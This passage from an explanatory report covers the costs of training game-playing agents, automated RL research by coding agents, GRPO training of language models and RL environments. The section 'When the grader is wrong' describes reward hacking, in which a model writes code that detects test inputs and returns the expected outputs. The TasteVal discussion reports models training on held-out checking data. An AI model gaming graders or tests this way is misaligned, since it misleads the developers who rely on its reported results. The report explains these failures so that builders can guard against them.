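DeepMind's AlphaStar, also from 2019, is at the other extreme. It played StarCraft II, a war game in which players control many units in real time. DeepMind trained 12 agents, some of them only to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, for a total of about 405,000 TPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to more than $800,000, not counting the ordinary processors that ran the game. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, which is short of superhuman.

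AlphaStar cost more than 5,000 times as much as Pluribus in the same year. The game and how much is already known about it can affect the cost far more than the year the system was built.

### Where the savings came from

In Stratego, training Ataraxos's players cost about 1/500 as much as training DeepNash. Ataraxos played 163 million games, 1/34 of DeepNash's total, so each game also cost about 1/15 as much. An H100's peak speed is roughly eight times that of one of DeepNash's chips, and it rents for a similar price. Newer hardware could therefore explain most of the lower cost per game, leaving a factor of about two for the simulator and other software. This split between hardware and software is only a rough guide, because real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed.

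| Source of saving | Go: ELF OpenGo to KataGo | Stratego: DeepNash to Ataraxos | Generals.io: zero v3 to the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused algorithm | None between the two, since both use AlphaZero's method | Not measured separately | Training filter from Ataraxos, about 2× |
| New techniques | At least 9×, including 2.6× from Go-specific ones | Probably most of the 34× reduction in games | Not measured separately |
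| Simulator software | Not measured | Perhaps part of a factor of 2 | 78× on the same machine |
| Hardware | None, since both used V100s | Perhaps 8× | 63× from running the simulator on a graphics processor |

Reuse accounts for little of the fall in training costs in this table, partly because of what the table compares. ELF OpenGo and KataGo both reused AlphaZero's method, so the method can't explain why one was cheaper to train than the other. Reuse saved both teams the work of inventing it. In the cost identity, reuse mainly removes a system's share of the cost of shared research, while new techniques, simulators and chips reduce the cost per run. New techniques also become reusable once their inventors publish them, as Ataraxos's training filter did.

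### What the training bills leave out

None of these figures includes salaries. One engineer's annual salary of $200,000 would pay for more than 30 Ataraxos training runs. DeepNash had 34 authors, while Ataraxos had six and Wu wrote the KataGo paper alone. Labour costs have therefore probably fallen too, but nobody has published the hours worked.

The figures also leave out trial runs. The Generals.io paper's tests of the training filter took 20 runs of 24 hours, and its reward tests took eight runs of 48 hours, with each run on one GPU. Together they used 864 GPU-hours, more than the 672 used for the final agent.

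OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of AI players for the video game Dota 2, for ten months while engineers kept changing the network, the inputs and the version of the game. They then trained a new team from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and the new team beat the original in more than 98% of games. The computing reported for a single run with a finished design can therefore be several times less than the computing used to develop it.

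Building a fast simulator also takes skilled work. Straka and colleagues wrote 145 tests and replayed 10,000 recorded games to check that their simulator matched the real game on every cell at every turn. The Stratego team had to implement awkward rules about repeated moves and endless chases on a graphics processor. They also designed 487 layers of input for the network, including a record of which pieces had threatened, fled from or protected others.

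Evaluation also costs money. Niemeijer received $1,300 for only 20 games, about a fifth of what training cost. The total consisted of a $1,000 fee, $100 for a win and $50 for each of four draws.

Published costs come mostly from projects that worked. If training costs $6,000 and one project in five succeeds, each success costs an average of $30,000 in training. The success rate is unknown because failed projects seldom lead to papers. At least one earlier learning agent for Generals.io, built by a research team, lost almost every game to the bot Human.exe.

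## Automating the engineering: learned update rules and coding agents

An engineer's salary can far exceed a project's training bill, so automating engineers' work could save more than reducing the cost of training. Some researchers have replaced the learning algorithm with a neural network. Others use search or language models to choose settings and write reward functions. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, can now take on a whole small project.

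### DiscoRL: a network that sets the targets

PPO and DQN are sets of formulas that people worked out by trial and error. The formulas determine what an agent's network should predict and how its outputs should change after new experience. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL replaces most of them with a second neural network, the meta-network. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe how they trained it:

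1. They start a large population of agents, each in its own environment. Each agent's network returns a policy and a long list of other numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. The meta-network reads an agent's recent actions, rewards and outputs. It returns targets for the policy and for the other numbers.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The researchers estimate how much reward the updated agents earn, and calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have altered that reward. This quantity is the meta-gradient.
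5. They adjust the meta-network in the direction that raises the reward, and repeat.

The fourth step uses the chain rule from calculus. If η stands for the meta-network's weights, θ′ for an agent's weights after an update and J for the reward that the updated agent earns, then:

dJ/dη = (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

In an invented example, an agent has two buttons, where the right one gives a reward of 1 and the left one gives 0. It presses the right button with probability 0.5. After a rewarded press, the meta-network sets a target probability of 0.5 + η, with η at 0.1, and the agent moves a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.6. Its new probability is 0.51, which is also its expected reward. Raising η by a small amount would raise that reward by a tenth as much, so the meta-gradient is 0.1. Because it is positive, training increases η, and the meta-network learns to make rewarded actions more likely.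 The real meta-network starts with random weights and has to learn its whole update rule in this way.

After discovery, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. Oh and colleagues found that some of the unassigned numbers had come to predict useful things, such as large rewards in the near future. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier version of the idea, which also learned an entire update rule, but from much simpler environments.

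The first rule, Disco57, was discovered using 57 Atari games. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it reached an interquartile mean (IQM) of 13.86 on those games, where 1 is the usual human baseline, and beat earlier rules designed by people. Its results on tasks that weren't used to discover it are better evidence of reuse. It worked well on ProcGen and on Crafter and NetHack, two games with very different observations and actions. Disco103, which was discovered using Atari, ProcGen and the 30 DMLab tasks, performed even better.

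Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. With two cores per chip, that is 61,440 chip-hours, or about $123,000 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepMind has released the rule, so others can use it without paying for its discovery. But PPO was already free, so Disco103 makes the next system cheaper only if it needs less experience or less tuning than PPO does.

### Two tests of how far the rule carries

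Discovery needs a varied supply of environments, which people normally have to build. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tried generating them with random neural networks instead. In each game, one random network determines how 32 numbers change after each of four possible actions. A second network picks a "correct" action for every situation, and a third scores the resulting numbers. The reward combines the two:

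reward = −½ (if the action differs from the "correct" one) + ½ × (score between −1 and 1)

Many such games would be pointless, so Gaspard kept only those in which a version of DQN learned to beat both always taking the same action and repeating a simple pattern of actions. Sixteen of these games made up the training set. Discovery took about 616 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,232 at $2 per GPU-hour.

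New agents trained with the resulting rule did better than agents trained with the untrained meta-network on all 26 test games, including six that people had designed. The table gives average scores on those six after 4 million steps. The agents had small networks and read numbers from the game's memory instead of images.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
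| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| Lunar Lander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

GREMLIN's rule was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34. The run that discovered the rule used about 225 million steps of experience, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57, so a longer run might do much better.

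Perhaps more surprisingly, Disco103 lost to DQN, an algorithm from 2015, in four of the six games. DeepMind had developed Disco103 with larger networks, images and up to 200 million steps per agent, and it may need conditions closer to those. A builder with a small network and budget can't assume the newest rule is the best.

The other test concerns Disco103's memory. Unlike PPO, the rule keeps a record, separate from the agent's weights, that carries over from one update to the next. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) examined what this memory does, mostly in small games such as Catch, where the player has to catch a falling ball with a paddle.

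One use of the memory is adjusting to different reward sizes, a problem that DreamerV3's developers solved by hand with symlog and two-hot bins. Luo multiplied every reward in Catch by a constant. Disco103 played well with constants from 0.001 to 1,000, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset its memory after every update. The memory therefore seems to help the rule adjust to small rewards. On a simplified version of Breakout, however, the rule handled every scale Luo tried even without the memory.

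Luo also swapped the left and right controls in Catch partway through training. Disco103 appeared to recover much faster than DQN, leading it by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the switch. Much of that apparent advantage came from a difference in replay buffer size, because DQN's buffer still contained experience from before the switch, when the controls worked the other way. With buffers of equal size, DQN led by 0.090. When Luo emptied the buffer at the switch, DQN led by 0.315.

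Disco103 adapted well in some cases. In the simplified Breakout, its average score fell only from 9.8 to 8.8 after the controls changed, while PPO finished at 5.3. It showed no clear advantage in finding rare rewards, solving puzzles of about the same depth as DQN.

### Language models that rewrite the algorithm

A learned rule such as Disco103 is a large set of numbers that nobody can easily read or repair. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the algorithm as ordinary code, which a language model rewrites for each task. The code has five replaceable parts, including how it processes observations and the loss for its value estimates. The language model first changes one part at a time, then combines changes.

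Each rewritten program needs a training run, so Li and colleagues test most of them briefly:

| Stage | Training steps | Random starting points |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | 50,000 | 1 |
| Second screening | 200,000 | 2 |
| Final test, for five programs | 1 million | 3 |

Testing 230 programs this way takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 to train them all in full. At $2 per GPU-hour, the testing costs $174 per task, excluding the cost of the language model.

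The search improved the average score in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 39.8% over 17 tasks for SAC, a common algorithm for continuous control, and 83.6% over five tasks for PPO. These gains depend heavily on the starting code, which was the team's own basic version. When the search started from good open-source versions of SAC, the median gain over nine tasks fell to 2.6%.

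| Task | Team's own SAC | After search | Open-source SAC | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |

On HalfCheetah, a builder who downloaded the better code would have scored higher than one who ran the full search from the weaker version. The same is true of four of the nine tasks. The reported gains may also be slightly overstated, because the team chose the best of five finalists using the same final test whose results it reports.

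Rewriting an algorithm can still help when the original fails outright. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, though results varied too much between runs for a builder to rely on the improvement. Separate searches also repeatedly produced similar changes. Sixteen of the 17 best SAC programs used a loss that limits the influence of very large errors, which suggests that some improvements are general enough for other builders to reuse.

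### Automatic settings and rewards

Population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, automates the choice of hyperparameters while an agent learns. It trains many agents at once with different hyperparameters. At intervals, the worst agents copy the weights and hyperparameters of the best, then change the hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2. Hyperparameters can therefore change during training, which is often desirable for the learning rate.

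This saves waiting time and an engineer's attention more than computing, since 20 copies use about as much computing as 20 separate runs. It also favours whichever setting is ahead at the moment. In Straka's long Generals.io runs, for example, it could have discarded the setting that won in the end.

Rewards are harder to automate because they define the task. The best-known early attempt was Eureka, which researchers at NVIDIA and several universities published in 2023. Eureka gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and Eureka used PPO to train a policy with each, then returned the results to GPT-4 for another round. After five rounds, or 80 training runs, Eureka kept the best reward function.

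Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. This is a strong result, though the experts' rewards came with the benchmarks and may not have been very good. Park and colleagues later showed that some hand-designed parts of such benchmarks hurt performance. Eureka also needed a separate measure of success to choose the best reward, so a person still had to define what counted as doing the task.

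A successor, *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), avoids the long search. GPT-4o splits a task into steps such as "move to object" and "grasp object", then writes code for a function Φ(s) that measures progress in situation s. The method uses Φ as the potential in the same kind of reward shaping that Straka used in Generals.io, and adds a bonus for success. A badly written Φ may slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best, so the robot still learns the right task as long as the test for success is correct.

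Zhang and colleagues' policies succeeded almost every time on two difficult tasks with simulated robot arms: pulling an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright. Two earlier methods based on language models succeeded less than 15% of the time. All the tasks came from simulators that provide quantities such as each object's position. On a real robot, someone has to supply those measurements first.

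### Connect Four in three hours

Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan (April 2026) tested a larger share of the work at once by giving coding agents three hours on consumer hardware to build an AlphaZero-style system for Connect Four. Such a system needs the rules in code, a network, tree search and a self-play loop, and all of it has to work early enough to leave time for training. Claude Opus 4.7's implementation won seven times out of eight when it moved first against a solver, a program that calculates the best moves exactly.

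This standard is demanding because the first player in Connect Four can always win with perfect play, but a single move that gives away the win can't be recovered against a flawless opponent. Kong, Ram and Yu's AlphaZero-style programs made at least one mistake in all 60 of their self-play games, although that test counted errors by either side. The standard is still easier than playing every position well, because a program that moves first only needs a winning answer to each of the solver's replies. With only eight attempts, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to over 99%.

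The choice of Connect Four limits what we can conclude from this result. Two researchers independently solved the game in 1988, and many explanations and working examples of AlphaZero for it are online, so the agent only had to rebuild a known method for a known game. That is still useful, because transferring an algorithm is mostly this kind of work, and a few hours on consumer hardware cost very little. But an agent facing a new game would have no published example to imitate and might have no solver to check its play against.

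### Improving an algorithm and choosing experiments

Agents do less well at improving a method than at rebuilding one. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research programs, each with a working training algorithm, and asked them to improve the algorithm. The programs ranged from reinforcement learning for language models to image generation and network pruning. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor and could test its ideas with a quick, approximate measure. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a measure the agent could not use.

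The scores run from 0 for a model that has learned nothing to 1 for a perfect result, with the original algorithm at 0.1. Above 0.1, the score depends on how much of the gap between the original algorithm and a perfect result the agent closed. For example, raising a success rate from 17% to 23.4% closes 7.7% of the gap to 100% and scores 0.169.

The six systems averaged 0.166, and the best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These low scores don't show that people would have done better, because a perfect result is often impossible in practice and Chi and colleagues didn't test any people. Of the 290 attempts, 124 (43%) left the algorithm worse than before, many of them only slightly. An engineer who accepted every change without testing it would still often have made the algorithm worse.

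More than half of the submissions the researchers could classify changed only how training was run, such as its length, the learning rate or which saved copy to keep. The rest changed how the model learned, and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference. The share that altered the learning method also rose with the agents' reasoning effort, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest.

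One task was a puzzle that a language model had to solve over several moves. The original program used reinforcement learning and solved 17% of held-out puzzles. The agents that reached 100% used a computer to calculate the best moves, generated many solved examples and trained the model to imitate them. Recognising that the task didn't need reinforcement learning took a kind of judgement that a fixed recipe can't provide.

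*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different skill, choosing experiments. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate coding agent carried it out. This agent was the same in every run. The eight research tasks included selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent, and kept the best human attempt on each task for comparison.

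They measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it could match a 40-hour expert attempt in about 17 hours. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the graphics processor, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary. In the cost identity, choosing experiments better reduces the number of training runs, and the lower cost per attempt reduces the cost of the engineering around them.

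The best models are quickly becoming more economical, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' scores about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 submissions from the models and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined several. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the result may be due as much to the 40-hour length of the projects as to the limits of AI. A builder applying a known method to a new task may not need an invention.

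### Which parts of the work agents do reliably

Benchmarks have clear goals and prepared files, which many engineering jobs lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from November, measures work that the company's own researchers handed to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement. In OpenAI's September post of the same name, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

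Agents' success varies greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's best and worst results: agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

Agents can notice a stalled run, restart it and work through a list of configurations, so watching runs and trying settings are the easiest parts of a new project to hand over to them. They are weaker at deciding whether a small improvement is real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured the variation between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different starting point, which is risky in reinforcement learning.

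Agents can also write rewards and encode inputs when a simulator already exists and someone has described success precisely. Connect Four shows that an agent can build the simulator itself for a small game with exact rules. Neither AI4AI-Bench nor TasteVal includes the harder task of simulating a real robot or building, which requires an engineer to measure it and check that the simulation behaves like it.

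Evaluation should be the last part of the work that a builder hands over to coding agents. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models then built their own test sets, and those built by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, often predicted the real score poorly. Some models also broke the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking their progress. The researchers found no such violations in the newest models' final submissions, but they had designed the tasks to prevent them.

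An unreliable agent can still save money if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose that an attempt costs $20, an engineer earns $119 an hour and the job would take that engineer three hours, or $357. If each attempt succeeds independently, the average cost is:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

With a 46% success rate and half an hour of checking, using an agent costs about $173, half the price of doing the job by hand. With a 25% success rate and two hours of checking, it costs about $1,030, nearly three times the price of doing it by hand. The second figure is probably too low, because real attempts are not independent and an agent that fails once may fail again for the same reason. Straka and colleagues had to check their simulator at length against the real game. An agent might have written the simulator in an afternoon, but a subtle error in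 it could have spoiled a week of training before anyone noticed.

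## Training language models by reinforcement learning: one recipe, many environments

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train the language models behind coding agents. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. It is therefore a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. A developer who can grade a finished answer can train the model with much the same methods used to train robot hands and racing drones.

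### Comparing answers to the same question

Developers first used PPO for this, but PPO needs a value function, which for a language model is usually a second network about as large as the first. It is also hard to train, because the grade normally arrives after the last token and the value function has to judge every token before it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a method that replaces the value function with a comparison between answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has four steps:

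1. The model writes several answers to one question.
2. A grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage from the scores in its group.
4. Training applies PPO's clipped objective, using the same advantage for every token in an answer, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

The advantage of answer i, with score rᵢ, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

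Suppose the model writes four answers and the grader gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the tokens in the first and fourth answers more likely and those in the other two less likely. If only the first answer had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer would then have an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

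If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which answers are better. Difficult questions therefore need large groups of answers. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 28% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and a 73% chance in 64 attempts.

The original formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 100 tokens gets. According to *OR Else* (2026), a later variant called Dr. GRPO corrects a bias in GRPO that can favour longer answers.

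The method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started from a pretrained language model that solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME, an American school mathematics competition. After 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, it solved 77.9%. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, and would get stuck as MuZero did in Montezuma's Revenge. Training language models therefore combines algorithm transfer with weight transfer, and the weight transfer makes a plain right-or-wrong reward usable.

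### Different graders and different settings

The grader is the part that changes most between skills. For mathematics, R1-Zero's developers compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, they ran the code on test cases. Other developers use the same approach to teach models to operate software, but each skill needs its own tasks, software setting and grader:

| Skill | Software setting | Example of a task | Grader |
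|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Often none | Solve a problem with a known answer | Compares the final answer |
| Programming | A code repository and its tools | Fix a bug | Runs tests |
| Computer use | A copy of a spreadsheet program | Make a table of revenue by region | Compares the file with a reference solution |
| Working out hidden rules | A puzzle game | Draw a path that obeys the rules | The game engine checks the path |

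The hyperparameters differ too. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question and a weight of 0.04 on the penalty for diverging from the reference model. R1-Zero used 16 answers and a weight of 0.001. A 2026 project on hidden-rule puzzles used eight attempts per game and no such penalty. Nobody appears to have settled on one set of values, but these projects trained different models, so the numbers don't show how much each task needed its own settings.

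### A coding environment from start to finish

In one common kind of environment, the model has to repair a bug. The builder picks a real code repository at a moment in its history when some of its tests fail, and packages it in a container with an operating system, libraries and tools so that it runs the same way on any machine. The prompt describes the problem. The model can read files, edit them and run commands, and it receives the resulting text after each action. When the model submits its work, the grader gives a reward of 1 if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do, and 0 otherwise.

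Setting up the container is the easy part. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe what else the builder has to do. The builder has to remove the repository's later history, where a model can find the official repair. They also have to show that the task is possible, for example by having a second person solve it without seeing the answer. The task also has to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

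The tests also need protection. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks for agents, uses two containers. The agent works in one, which holds the materials and some tests it can run freely. The hidden tests run in the other, which the agent can reach only by submitting its work.

### When the grader is wrong

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, whether or not the behaviour is what the developer wanted. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a repair. Three are honest failures, and the fourth adds code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. The cheat then gets the same advantage, +1.73, as a lone correct answer would. In general, when a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of:

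√((1 − p) / p)

For one success in 64 attempts, this is about 7.9. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on hard tasks, where legitimate attempts rarely succeed and give the model little else to learn from.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to such exploits, known as reward hacking. Achieving this resistance takes many rounds of training a model, finding an exploit and repairing the grader. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

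Tasks without an exact answer are even harder to grade. To judge helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a second language model on 66,000 comparisons between answers. It did not use such learned graders for mathematics and programming because models learn to exploit them. It also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

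A grader can also be correct but incomplete. R1-Zero's grader checked the answer and its format but not whether people could follow the reasoning, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Graders are an ongoing expense because the model keeps changing. A grader that worked for last year's model may have a flaw that a more capable model can exploit. DeepSeekMath experimented with retraining its learned grader as the model improved, reusing 10% of the older data each time. Tasks need replacing too. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A Go simulator, by contrast, never needs replacing, because the rules of Go define winning exactly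 and self-play automatically supplies a harder opponent.

### What environments cost and who builds them

Most prices are private, so the best evidence comes from interviews and industry reports:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–$2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
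| A supplier's contract with a laboratory | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

The website price comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, which also reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these website copies to train ChatGPT Agent. The other figures come from Barber and Denain, whose interviewees included people who sell environments. Exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as shared ones.

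One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. If 200 tasks cost $500 each, the average cost per task, including the application, is $600 for a $20,000 website and $2,000 for a $300,000 copy of Slack. Each additional task that uses the same application costs only $500. Coding environments often contain a single task each, so their cost is spread over fewer tasks.

Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, and SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 such companies. Companies that used to sell human-labelled data, such as Surge and Mercor, now sell environments too. Laboratories are also moving more of the work in-house, which avoids suppliers' margins and keeps their training priorities secret. Barber and Denain found that maintaining quality while producing more tasks was the hardest problem. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work.

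Total spending on environments is large but smaller than spending on computing. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that laboratories should spend at least $500 on a task, because training on a bad one wastes expensive computing. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in high prices, but the argument is sound if a laboratory spends thousands of dollars training on each task.

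A small builder can now rent the algorithm. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, an older reasoning model. A full day would cost $2,400, about as much as five tasks at $500 each. The customer still has to supply the tasks and define the grader.

### Environments that language models generate

Language models can already produce some environments with little human help. Ning, Liu and colleagues (*WITNESS*, 2026) built a pipeline that turns a short description of a rule into a complete puzzle game. In each game, the player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. The game never states the rules the path must obey, so the player has to work them out from rejected attempts.

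The pipeline generates two separate programs for each rule and compares them on test boards. If their results still differ after several revisions, it discards the rule. It also checks that the rule excludes some otherwise valid paths and differs from earlier rules. Next it generates levels and rejects any that random play or a simple strategy solves too easily. Finally, a language model plays the game without being given the rule, to test whether a player can discover it.

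The filters rejected 97% of the candidate levels and kept 760, which implies roughly 25,000 candidates. Levels were evidently easy to generate, and most of the value came from filtering out the bad ones automatically. This worked because a program can find every correct solution on a small grid by listing every path. No such list exists for a copy of Slack, and one laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies written by language models were too buggy to be useful. People still had to play the Witness validation and test games to provide a human standard for the scores.

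### Whether one environment helps with another

A builder would need fewer environments if training in one improved performance in many others. DeepSeekMath reported such transfer between closely related tasks. Its reinforcement learning used only questions from two English-language sets, but scores on two Chinese sets also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. Transfer to distant skills was weaker. R1-Zero, trained on reasoning problems, remained limited at writing and general question answering.

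Witness is a stricter test because its developers kept the rules of the test games out of training. Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 22 games using a version of GRPO. The reward was +1 for each level solved, +0.5 for finishing all ten levels and −0.005 for each call to the model. Training took about 950 GPU-hours, or $1,900 at $2 per GPU-hour.

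They then tested the model on 17 private games with new rules. The score for a solved level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (people's average actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 0.25 on a level. Level scores are capped at 1.15, an unsolved level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Over the first five levels, the average score rose from 2.1 to 5.4 out of 100, and the number of levels solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. This is a clear improvement from a very low base. A model that solved only the first level of every game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7.

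Another experiment gives a clue about what the model learned. On eight validation games, Ning and colleagues compared scores with and without a written statement of the rules:

| Model | Rules hidden | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| The same model after 10 rounds of training | 15.9 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, without this training | 59.9 | 97.8 |

Training nearly doubled the model's score when it had to discover the rules and raised it almost fivefold when the rules were supplied. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have been better planning under known rules. Opus 5's main difficulty was finding the rules.

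The average score also rose by 4.1 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.2) across four outside benchmarks on inferring rules and testing hypotheses. The clearest improvements were 4.8 points at breaking unfamiliar ciphers and 2.3 at choosing informative experiments. On a test of whether models try to disprove their own ideas, the gain was 6.1 points but could have been due to chance. All four benchmarks use skills close to those in the puzzles, so they provide little evidence about less similar tasks, such as filing expenses.

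A smaller model with 9 billion parameters did not improve with the same games and settings, so reusing an environment can fail when the model is too weak to get useful rewards from it.

### General models and specialists on ARC-AGI-3

A general model could make a specialised system unnecessary if it played a new game well without training on it. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, tests this. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the best general models scored below 1% in March 2026.

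Specialised programs were ahead at first. In August 2025, one from Tufa Labs won a preview contest with 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. By December 2026, general models were scoring far higher. The table combines results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

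| System | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest for purpose-built systems with 72.56%. Contest entries have to run offline under strict computing limits, which makes this result impressive but not directly comparable with the others. The specialist also had some connection to general models. ARC Prize (2026) describes the lab's leading entry in June as a small open language model that played by writing and running Python code.

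The software around a model can matter as much as the model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. In the Witness games, Opus 5's score rose from 30.6 to 68.1 when it used a system that could run code. The score was only 4.4 when counting just the levels where the model produced the winning moves without code. Most of the solved levels depended on programs that searched for or generated solutions, so the general model was in effect building a small specialised solver during the game.

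In its provider's set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. This does not establish superhuman play, because the baseline was the median among members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. Evidence from commercial video games is similarly limited. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a long role-playing game. Many ordinary players also finish that game, so beating it is a much lower standard than defeating a champion, as the specialised agents for Stratego and Generals.io did.

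### When a specialist is still worth building

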